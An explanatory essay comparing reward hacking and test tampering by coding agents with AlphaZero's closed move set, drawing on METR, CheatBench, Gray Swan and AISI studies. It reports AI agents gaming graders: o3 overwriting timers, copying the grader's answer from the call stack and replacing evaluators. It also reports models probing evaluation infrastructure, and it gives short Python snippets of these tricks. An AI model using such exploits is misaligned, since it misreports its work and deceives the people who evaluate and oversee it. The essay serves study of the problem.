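# Test tampering by coding agents compared with AlphaZero-style search systems

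## What is being compared, and what counts as test tampering?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the results of its actions and using an algorithm to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers optimize both AlphaZero-style systems and coding agents hard in this way, but the two differ sharply in how they reach high scores. As far as anyone has reported, AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017, and its close relatives have raised their scores only by playing better. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, sometimes raise theirs without doing the task better. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, or tamper with the tests themselves.

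### The two kinds of system

AlphaZero is a narrow search system, meaning a program that searches a fixed set of moves or building blocks for the one that scores best. At each turn, all it can do is look ahead and pick a move from the list that the rules of the game allow. It receives the result when the game ends.

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task over many steps by reading and writing files and running commands. It receives the result of each command before choosing the next. When it stops, a grader, which can be code, tests or a timer, scores the outcome. For software, the grader usually consists of unit tests, which are short programs that call one piece of the code with a known input and compare the output with the expected one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from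 Python projects, where a repair counts only if the failing tests now pass and no other test has broken.

Developers use such graders both to evaluate finished models and to train new ones. In training, the pass or fail result becomes the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this arrangement, usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. METR, a group that tests new models before release, notes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model receives no reward during evaluation. If it cheats during evaluation, the cheating is evidence of something it learned in training, presumably on similar tasks.

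Both systems can be described as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function *R* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*). A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and *J*(π) is the average total reward the policy earns, with later rewards discounted. In chess, a state is a position and *A* holds the legal moves. For a coding agent, a state is roughly everything on the machine where it works, and *A* holds every command it could type. The set *A* is called the action space, and it is closed if it is a fixed list of moves and open if it includes running arbitrary code.

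### A sorting function, a test file and a timer

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that puts any list of whole numbers in ascending order, as fast as possible. The agent works in a folder and writes its answer in a file named `solution.py`. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, gave agents a folder much like this one, in which they could view, edit and run every file, the testing script included. In the sorting task a single file, `test.py`, holds both the tests and the timer:

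```python
import time
from solution import sort_list

cases = [([3, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3]),
         ([5, 5, 1], [1, 5, 5]),
         ([], [])]

start = time.perf_counter()
passed = all(sort_list(x) == y for x, y in cases)
elapsed = time.perf_counter() - start
```

If `passed` is true, a shorter `elapsed` means a better score. The agent has at least five ways to do well.

| Submission | What the agent writes | Sorts any list? | Grader intact? | Classification |
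|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected solution | Merge sort: split the list, sort each half, merge the halves | Yes | Yes | Honest work |
| Unexpected solution | Radix sort, which orders numbers digit by digit and never compares two of them | Yes | Yes | Honest work |
| Special-casing | "If the input is [3, 1, 2], return [1, 2, 3]", and so on for the other cases | No | Yes | Reward hacking, but not tampering |
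| Edited test | In `test.py`, the line `passed = True` in place of the comparison | Perhaps not | No | Tampering |
| Altered timer | In `solution.py`, the extra line `time.perf_counter = lambda: 0.0` | Perhaps | No | Tampering |

The altered timer works because Python keeps one shared copy of its `time` module. Once `solution.py` has replaced the clock function, `test.py` reads zero at the start and end, so the run appears to take no time. The test file never changes, so an alarm on edits to `test.py` would not go off. METR found OpenAI's o3 doing something similar on a real task, where it disabled the step that makes a timer wait for the graphics chip to finish.

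Test tampering is raising a score by changing the grader or what it measures, instead of doing the work. Special-casing is writing code that gives the right output only on the tested inputs. Reward hacking includes both, and means getting a high score in ways the designer did not intend. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) further divides tampering into interference with the reward function, as with the edited test, and interference with the information that reaches it, as with the altered timer.

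Some real cases don't fit neatly into the table, and researchers use different rules to count them. Reading the test file is usually innocent, and *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count it as reward hacking as long as the agent edits nothing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) does list it as a hack, called test introspection, when submitted code opens the test file as it runs to look up the expected answer. Gabor and colleagues group test introspection with hardcoded answers. Because it doesn't alter the grader, it belongs with special-casing. Gabor and colleagues also have a grey category for heuristic solutions, such as a function that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed guess for large ones. Such a solution may be the best effort of an agent that could not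 solve the problem.

Test edits that gain the agent nothing are a bigger problem when comparing rates. In one *EvilGenie* run, Google's Gemini changed the testing script even though its solution was correct under the original script. Gabor and colleagues counted the run as reward hacking, and the escalation-channel study also counts edits regardless of the quality of the answer. Published rates of test editing can therefore include runs in which the agent also solved the task.

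None of these rules depends on what the agent understood. Guidance on cheating in evaluations from NIST, the US standards institute, likewise defines cheating by whether the evaluator's intent was violated, regardless of the model's own intent. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by NIST researchers Hamin and Edelman, uses a category called grader gaming that is broad enough to include both special-casing and disabled assertions, and distinguishes it from finding a leaked solution online. Leaving understanding out of the definition matters for a comparison with AlphaZero. If tampering required understanding, a system without it could not tamper by definition, and knowledge would be assumed as the explanation before anyone had looked at the evidence.

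A surprising but legal move is different from all of this. In 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, astonished experts with Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats it as welcome novelty, because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win. Radix sort has the same status in the table. Its example of unwelcome novelty is a boat in the video game Coast Runners that kept circling to hit targets for points and never finished the race. The boat's actions were all legal and the scoring code ran as written, but the designers had attached points to the wrong thing. This is reward hacking without tampering, so a closed list of moves does not rule out reward hacking in general.

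Krakovna and colleagues concede that no objective test separates welcome novelty from gaming. Tampering is easier to identify because one can check whether the grader or its inputs changed, though Skalse and colleagues call even this distinction somewhat imprecise. The boundary between the task and the grader is partly the designer's choice. If the developer's score deducted points for any change to `test.py`, editing the file would become an ordinary bad move within the task.

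### Four candidate explanations

Skalse and colleagues give a definition that helps to keep the explanations apart. Take a set of policies Π, and let *J*₁ be the score from the grader and *J*₂ the value to the designer. The pair is hackable if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In the sorting task, π submits merge sort and π′ submits the special-cased function, which runs faster on the three test lists and is useless on any other. A designer can remove the problem by limiting what the system can do, so that π′ is no longer in Π, or by changing the grader until the two rankings no longer conflict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if Π includes every possible policy, including randomized ones, a pair of measures is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. For any finite set of policies,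 however, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. Hackability means only that hacking is possible, and whether a system that could adopt π′ does so depends on how it searches, what it knows and how it was trained.

**The action space.** On this explanation, AlphaZero doesn't tamper with its score because no legal move can change it. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume an agent cannot affect its own task specification, an assumption that holds in a sealed simulator but fails in the real world. NIST notes that running code gives an agent especially wide scope to act because it lets the agent interact with its surroundings so flexibly. A small set of moves doesn't rule out tampering, however, because those moves may have effects outside the game. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a particular sequence of ordinary game moves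 execute arbitrary code.

**The nature of the check.** Three properties need separate names.

- A target is *checkable* if a machine can test cheaply whether a system has attained it. Sorting qualifies, since a short program can confirm that a list is in order and has kept all its numbers. So does winning at chess.
- A check is *complete* if it passes only what the designer wanted. The three test cases above are far from complete, and special-casing exploits exactly that gap.
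- A check is *protected* if the system being scored cannot alter its verdict. Making `test.py` read-only would stop the edited test but not the altered timer, because the agent's code still runs in the same process as the clock.

A check can be complete but unprotected, such as an exhaustive test in a file that the agent can rewrite, or protected but incomplete, such as three weak tests on a separate, sealed machine. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses a similar set of terms: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Scalability is close to checkability. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent a signal reflects, so it also covers tests that reject correct work. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay reliable under hostile inputs and continued optimization. It covers both weak tests and editable ones, which need to be distinguished when the question is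 about tampering.

**Situational awareness** is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances: that it is an AI in training or under test, how its work is graded, and what its designers want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree that researchers can test through behavior, and warns against confusing it with awareness in the philosophical sense. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, which has three conditions. The model knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, it can recognize which stage it is in, and this knowledge is self-locating, meaning that the model connects it to itself. The paper's example is a film star with amnesia who reads about himself in a newspaper. He learns facts about the actor but will not act on them until he realizes that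 he is that actor.

For tampering, a different division is more useful:

- *Knowledge of how the grader works*: the score comes from three cases and one clock.
- *Knowledge of what the designer wants*: a function that sorts any list.
- *Knowledge of being trained or tested*: the folder is an exercise, and no customer is waiting for the code.

The behavior a grader rewards can differ from what the designer wants. To test which of the two a model follows, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards a certain behavior while users or developers want the opposite, and the other set reversed the roles. They then measured whose preference each copy followed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI found in 2026 that models can reason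 at length about how a task is scored while using "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, so a model may reason about its grader without determining whether it is being trained or evaluated. METR notes that the Coast Runners program had no concept of what a race was for, while modern language models can often say that a plan goes against the user's intention and still carry it out.

*AI Awareness* (2025) offers another three-way split, into recognizing whether the model is in training or deployment, detecting risks in the environment, and adapting decisions to the situation. The last is behavior rather than knowledge, so testing whether knowledge causes tampering requires measuring the two separately.

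General programming skill is easily mistaken for all three kinds of knowledge. A skilled model with no notion of its own circumstances could work out from the code that reassigning `time.perf_counter` makes the program report zero, as it might in a debugging exercise. A model with situational awareness would also know that this clock produces its own score. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a model knowing how evaluators test language models in general and using that knowledge when it is being tested itself. Stronger models tend to have both more programming skill and more situational awareness, so finding that they tamper more, or in cleverer ways, would not by itself show which was responsible.

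AlphaZero was trained on the results of games against itself. A coding agent starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of human text and code, and then practices on tasks with automatic graders. If some of those graders were weak, training may have directly rewarded special-casing or tampering and made it a habit. This explanation competes with situational awareness, because a model can tamper out of habit without reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can act in ways that reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) takes the opposite position on tampering, that a model must know it is in training even to consider it.

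AlphaZero and a coding agent differ greatly in several of these ways at once, so comparing only those two cannot show which difference affects test tampering. That requires intermediate cases, such as search systems that write programs, agents with restricted access to their tests, and simple learners that have no information about their situation. Which of these factors actually differ between the two kinds of system, and which of them affect tampering?

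## What have coding agents done to tests, graders and timers?

In June 2025 METR published an early detailed record of coding agents cheating their graders. METR had been running new models on software and AI-research tasks. It had first tried the tasks on people and other agents to make sure the instructions were clear and the scoring was hard to cheat. Several models cheated anyway, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Most of METR's examples come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model it tested before release.

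### How o3 got past its graders

In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The kernel had to compute a prefix sum, the list of running totals of some numbers. For example, the prefix sum of 3, 1, 2 is 3, 4, 6. The grader computed the correct answer with its own code, called o3's function on the same input, compared the two results and timed o3's function.

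During grading, o3's function returned the grader's own answer instead of computing one. While a Python function runs, Python keeps a call stack, which records the function that called it, that function's caller, and so on, together with their variables. The code o3 wrote searched the stack until it reached the grader's variables, found the correct answer there and returned it, so the grader compared its answer with itself. If the search found no stored answer, the code ran a real kernel, so the function would have behaved normally for anyone who tried it outside the grader.

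The same file contained the timer exploit mentioned earlier. A program hands a job to the graphics chip and carries on before the job is finished. To time the job accurately, a timer has to call a synchronization function, which waits for the chip to finish, before reading the clock. When o3's file loaded, it replaced this function with one that did nothing, so the solution appeared to take almost no time.

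In another run, o3 used a feature of PyTorch, the software library in use, that lets a programmer create a new kind of tensor (an array of numbers) and decide what happens when a program compares it with another. o3 returned a tensor for which every test of equality came out true. It had the right shape and number type to pass the grader's preliminary checks, but it took up the memory of a single number.

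In a task based on programming-contest problems in Rust, o3 replaced the function that the scoring script used to judge each answer with one that always reported success. The first substitute failed because it was an ordinary function, and the script needed an asynchronous one that it could wait for. o3 diagnosed the mismatch, rewrote the substitute, and had its program submit a trivial piece of Rust code for every problem, and the script printed an accuracy of 1.0.

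Two of these tricks take only a few lines in the sorting task described earlier, where `test.py` compares `sort_list(x)` with an expected list `y`:

```python
import sys

def sort_list(x):                  # fetches the stored answer
    return sys._getframe(1).f_locals["y"]

class AlwaysEqual(list):           # redefines equality
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

The function reads its caller's variables and returns `y`. A `sort_list` that returned an empty `AlwaysEqual` list would also pass every case. As with the altered timer, neither version changes `test.py`.

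Fetching the stored answer is a form of test introspection, and so special-casing. The other three exploits are test tampering.

### How often o3 did it

METR counted reward hacking on two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST. RE-Bench consists of research-engineering problems like those AI developers work on, and HCAST is a much larger set of software tasks.

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Share | METR's example |
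|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | 25% | Overwriting the timer or copying the grader's answer |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 of 28 | 43% | Replacing the evaluator or looking for leaked solutions |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | 100% | Computing the answer in advance and storing it, so that the script seems fast |
| **All RE-Bench tasks** | 39 of 128 | 30% | |
| Number List Steganography | 6 of 18 | 33% | Hiding data in an extra attribute of a new kind of list |
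| File Recovery | 2 of 6 | 33% | Ignoring the C template and writing in Python |
| **All HCAST tasks** | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% | |

The rate of tampering was lower than these figures because METR counted every form of reward hacking. More than half of the RE-Bench cases come from LLM Foundry, where the typical trick was to do the slow work beforehand, which doesn't alter the grader. Neither HCAST example involves changing a grader. On the Rust task, METR also counted runs in which o3 searched for stored answers that did not exist, because the searching looked to METR like a habit from training.

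METR describes reward hacking as more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST (the raw counts give about 41). It offers three possible reasons. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. The two collections also used different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. All three differed at once, so METR's data cannot separate their effects. Experiments that change only an agent's access to its tests are better evidence on the effect of seeing the scoring function.

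One task, LLM Foundry, also widens the gap considerably. Without it, the RE-Bench rate falls to 18 of 107 runs, or 17 percent, about 23 times the HCAST rate.

METR also used different methods to detect cheating on RE-Bench and HCAST. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three task families where they had found cheating. The full reading uncovered many more cases, because many of o3's attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. HCAST scores have a ceiling, so METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs of an older Claude model, it found five real cases in total, of which the high-score method caught three and the Claude monitor four. The true HCAST rate may well be higher than 0.7 percent, but to close the gap with RE-Bench,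 the monitor would have had to miss more than 300 cases while catching eight, and that small comparison gives no evidence of such a high miss rate.

### Did o3 know that it was cheating?

METR directly tested its view that models knowingly go against users' wishes. After o3 produced one reward-hacking plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably said that its actions did fit the user's wishes. Also, a model that recognizes a bad plan when asked about it may not have made that judgment while planning.

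OpenAI helped METR examine the private reasoning that o3 wrote before acting. METR built a classifier for reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries, then shared the 15 highest-scoring examples and 10 random ones. In the flagged examples, o3 reasoned about the hacks in much the same terms as in its visible output, so the exploits were planned. It is harder to tell from this evidence whether o3 was weighing the user's wishes at the time.

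A comment in the kernel code describes the function as a solution for "the Kaggle scorer". Kaggle is a website that hosts data-science competitions, but METR was doing the scoring. So o3 seems to have understood exactly how the grader worked but been wrong about whose it was. METR acknowledges that models may treat some tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

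Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added various sentences to the LLM Foundry prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first reply contained a plan to reward hack:

- With the original prompt, the share was 80 percent.
- A request to use only methods that the designer likely intended raised it to 95 percent.
- "Please do not cheat" left it at 80 percent.
- A request not to reward hack brought it to 70 percent.
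- So did a longer message, which told o3 that Stanford researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease and asked it to take no shortcuts.

With 20 runs per prompt, a drop from 80 to 70 percent is a difference of two runs, so these differences could easily be chance. The results are still hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding, because a model that had misread the task should have changed its behavior when the instructions became explicit. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell the Alzheimer's story was contrived.

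People who did the same tasks for METR had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. This comparison makes the people look slightly better than it should because, as METR points out, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and on rare occasions they did so. Without those options, some of them might have exploited the grader too.

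### What agents have done since

Developers responded partly by hiding their tests, and agents have tried to uncover them. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Rogero recounts it, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same setup, and METR declined to treat its scores as a sound measure of its ability.

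Coding agents now commonly look up known solutions too. The software company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that Claude had retrieved a known fix in 63 percent of the successful attempts. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

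Even well-known benchmarks can have graders that agents can alter. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes how researchers at UC Berkeley built an agent that scored 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely quoted measures of coding ability, by forcing every test to report a pass. This shows that the benchmark's check was unprotected. It doesn't show how often ordinary agents would tamper with the tests, because the researchers designed this agent to do so.

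### Cheating rates in late 2026

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker of model risks on December 1, 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 percent. Gray Swan's own announcement gives the lowest rate as 0.7 percent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent). Even the low rates matter, because agents at work meet opportunities to cheat many times a day.

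*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, found much more cheating. The researchers tested nine agents in ten categories of work, from mathematical proofs to business documents and board games. In most categories, they set a hard assignment and planted a clue, such as a log file, that led to an answer the agent was supposed to find for itself. Noticing the clue was allowed, but opening the answer usually counted as cheating. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

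Press reports of CheatBench give different figures because the list of models changed. In September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported cheating rates from 48.2 percent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 percent for Grok 4.6. By October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reported a range from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for a newer Grok. The minimum dropped mainly because one new model, Claude Opus 5.5, was added, so the two reports are not evidence that cheating fell steeply in a month.

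The overall score is also a poor guide to how these agents behave when writing code. The table shows it alongside results for two of the ten categories, and includes Gray Swan's figure where both organizations tested the same model version.

| Agent | CheatBench overall | Software engineering | Board games | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% | 50% | – |
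| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | 2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 25% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% | 34% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 82% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% | 0% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 93% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 100% | 50.9% |

GPT-6 Sol cheated in most categories but never in software engineering, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on about two thirds of its software tasks. The 20 software tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, each with a note saying that it was a work test for a job interview. The main offense was seeking out the existing fix in the project's history or online. Tampering with the evaluation also counted as cheating, but Phan and colleagues report one combined figure, so even the software results don't show how often models tampered with tests.

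The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a 14.1 percent rate of attempted cheating. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model reviewing the runs may have missed some cases.

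AISI once accidentally misconfigured a test environment, which made the task impossible. The model being tested kept trying, to the point of attempting to reach AISI's own evaluation infrastructure from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Among the models AISI tested, the more capable ones did not cheat more often. AISI suggests that the details of each model's training matter more than raw ability. But on coding benchmarks, Cursor found that newer and more sophisticated models cheated far more than older ones, though OpenAI's GPT models did not follow this pattern. Phan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three newer agents on matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and also acted on fewer of those they found, so weaker searching only partly explains their lower cheating rates.

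### Why the benchmarks disagree

Gray Swan lists a model it calls "GPT6-Astra" among those with rates below 10 percent, while the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench puts GPT-6 Astra at 47 percent. The two benchmarks' rankings are more similar than their rates. Claude Opus 5.5 does well on both, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash do badly on both. Much of the difference in rates comes from what each team counts.

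In CheatBench's creative-writing task, an interviewer asks the agent for a piece at least as good as another candidate's. The agent can find that candidate's text through log files, and no instruction forbids opening it. Phan and colleagues count opening it as cheating, because anyone in a job interview would know that the work has to be their own. They argue that real users never list every forbidden shortcut, and that an explicit ban would make the task a test of obedience and hint that someone is watching. AISI counts an action only if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, so opening this file would count only if the task's scope excluded it.

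There is a reasonable case for the narrower rule. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug is usually glad if it finds an existing fix, and Phan and colleagues accept that looking up a reference can be legitimate in an ordinary request. Their whole classification depends on the agent reading the social situation correctly, so some of what they record as cheating could be the agent misreading it.

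Adding the words "Don't cheat!" to CheatBench's prompts cut GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate from 47.4 to 2.8 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0 to 13.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9 to 58.9, and it rose slightly when the reminder instead told the model to do its own work. Nearly all of Astra's measured cheating therefore depended on the rule being unstated. In contrast, o3 ignored the same request in METR's test, although METR tried it on only one task. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that developers have made models extremely keen to follow instructions, sometimes almost to a fault.

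Misreading does not explain every case. Claude Opus 5, asked to design a protein for a manager assessing its skills, had seven designs rejected and then went looking for a colleague's files. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, then opened the file with its next command. Agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the episodes in which they voiced suspicion of a test of their honesty, compared with 62.3 percent of the rest. That gap may partly reflect which models tend to voice suspicions.

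Asking the model afterwards does not settle such cases either. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said the action had been allowed, which some of them may have believed.

Reported cheating rates depend partly on whether a study counts failed attempts. CheatBench counts many of them, as METR did with o3, while other researchers count only cheating that worked. Three studies of Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, used different definitions, and a broader definition raises the rate even when the agents behave the same way. NIST looked for challenges that an agent had solved by finding the solution online, and identified three instances for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked. A later audit found that 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 percent, had relied on looking up public solutions or overwriting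 tests. *Every Model Cheats* also counts failed attempts, probing of the infrastructure, and any web search that names the challenge.

With CheatBench, Phan and colleagues wanted to see what agents do when a task gets difficult. In half of its categories, an honest agent has practically no chance of the best verdict. The jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts a planted number, the protein checker accepts only sequences from a colleague's file, and every valid entry in the drawing contest stays in sixth place. The agent sees only that its best work keeps failing. CheatBench therefore measures cheating under sustained failure, and its rates should be higher than rates from a mixture of ordinary tasks. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with an evaluation function, and its rates for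 13 somewhat older models ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent.

Phan and colleagues ran six models both in their developers' own agent software and in one general-purpose program. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases with Meta's software and 96.6 percent with the general-purpose program. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, at 51.7 and 49.2 percent. A published rate therefore measures a model and its software together, which supports METR's suspicion that agent software, or scaffolding, contributed to the 43-fold gap METR reported.

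A single sentence in the prompt can affect how often an agent cheats as much as the choice of model does. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess evaluation by Goodhart Labs in which the agent plays against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and can reach a chess engine from its workspace. Asking that engine for moves counts as cheating. The original prompt said the evaluators wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do on its own. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90 percent of 20 games, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30 percent. When the sentence was changed to refer to chess ability "with other players", the rates dropped to 15 percent and zero.

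CheatBench's board-game category uses chess and Go, two of the games that AlphaZero mastered, and starts the agent from a favorable position. The agent has a tool for making moves, but it can also open files, send requests to other programs, and change the game by editing its files. Grok 4.7 cheated in every episode, by asking for outside help with its moves or by editing the game files.

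## Why has AlphaZero never altered its own score?

Unlike the agents in CheatBench's board games, AlphaZero cannot edit the files that store its game, because none of its outputs can access a file. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the design that imposes this limit.

### How AlphaZero picks a move and learns from it

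AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position *s* and outputs a list of probabilities **p**, one for each possible move, and a number *v* that predicts how the game will end for the player about to move. This number ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

The search looks ahead by building a tree, in which each node is a position and each branch is a legal move. During training it ran 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree, always taking the move *a* with the highest value of

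*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives this formula. *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, and *P* is the probability the network gave the move. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves from that position, and *C* is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second favors moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

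When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the resulting *v* to update the averages of the moves that led there. If the walk reaches the end of a game, the search uses the exact result under the rules instead of *v*.

After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses a move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The program then applies the rules of the game to the final position, which gives the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

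*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. In the second, **π** is the share of visits that the search gave to each move (it does not stand for a policy here). This term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those shares. The third term, called regularization, discourages large parameters. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so copying the search improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero began with random parameters and played 44 million games of chess against itself.

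### What a move can reach

In chess, AlphaZero chooses from 4,672 move codes. Each code combines one of the 64 squares with one of 73 ways to move a piece from it: 56 along the lines a queen can travel, eight knight's moves, and nine for promoting a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook. Go needs 362 codes, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. Most of the chess codes are illegal in any given position, and the program sets their probabilities to zero.

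A move changes the position, and the rules determine the result, *z*, from the final position. No move can write to *z*, the rules or the network's parameters. AlphaZero's only estimate of its own success is *v*, the network's prediction of *z*. Training compares *v* with *z*, so a false prediction increases the loss. If *v* were the score, the network could get a perfect score by predicting a win everywhere.

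Every policy available to AlphaZero is therefore a way of choosing legal moves. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the policy set Π contains no policy that tampers with the score, and the worst policy in it only plays badly. Because AlphaZero has no way to tamper, its record is not evidence of whether it would do so if it could.

The evidence that AlphaZero has never altered its own score is its design and a lack of reports that it did, not an audit of the 44 million training games or the code that scored them. Collections of surprising AI behavior can't replace such an audit. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 cases in *AI Finds A Way* and present AlphaGo as a success, but they selected their cases and note that researchers seldom document such behavior formally. A bug in the game code could in principle have given AlphaZero a way to alter its score, as simulator bugs have for other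 game-playing programs.

AlphaZero's training score also differed from real chess because DeepMind cut off chess and shogi games that went on too long and counted them as draws. A losing player could have turned a −1 into a 0 by dragging the game out. This would have been reward hacking without tampering, like the boat that circled for points, but Silver and colleagues do not report it happening.

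### Adding a move that records a win

Suppose a programmer adds a 4,673rd move code, "record a win". It is legal in every position, ends the game at once and sets *z* to +1 for the player who chose it. Nothing else changes, and the network starts from random parameters and is given no description of what the new code does.

White has 20 legal first moves in chess, so adding "record a win" makes 21. An untrained network gives each move a probability of about 5 percent and rates the resulting positions as about even. Because the selection formula favors untried moves, the search tries "record a win" within about its first 21 simulations. That simulation ends the game with a result of +1, so the new move's *Q* becomes 1 while the others stay near 0.

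From then on, most simulations go to the new move. With *C* set to 2.5, the starting value in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, and ignoring the random noise that AlphaZero adds to encourage exploration, the 800 visits split as follows:

| First move | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Record a win" | about 740 | 92% |
| Each of the 20 ordinary moves | 3 | 0.4% |

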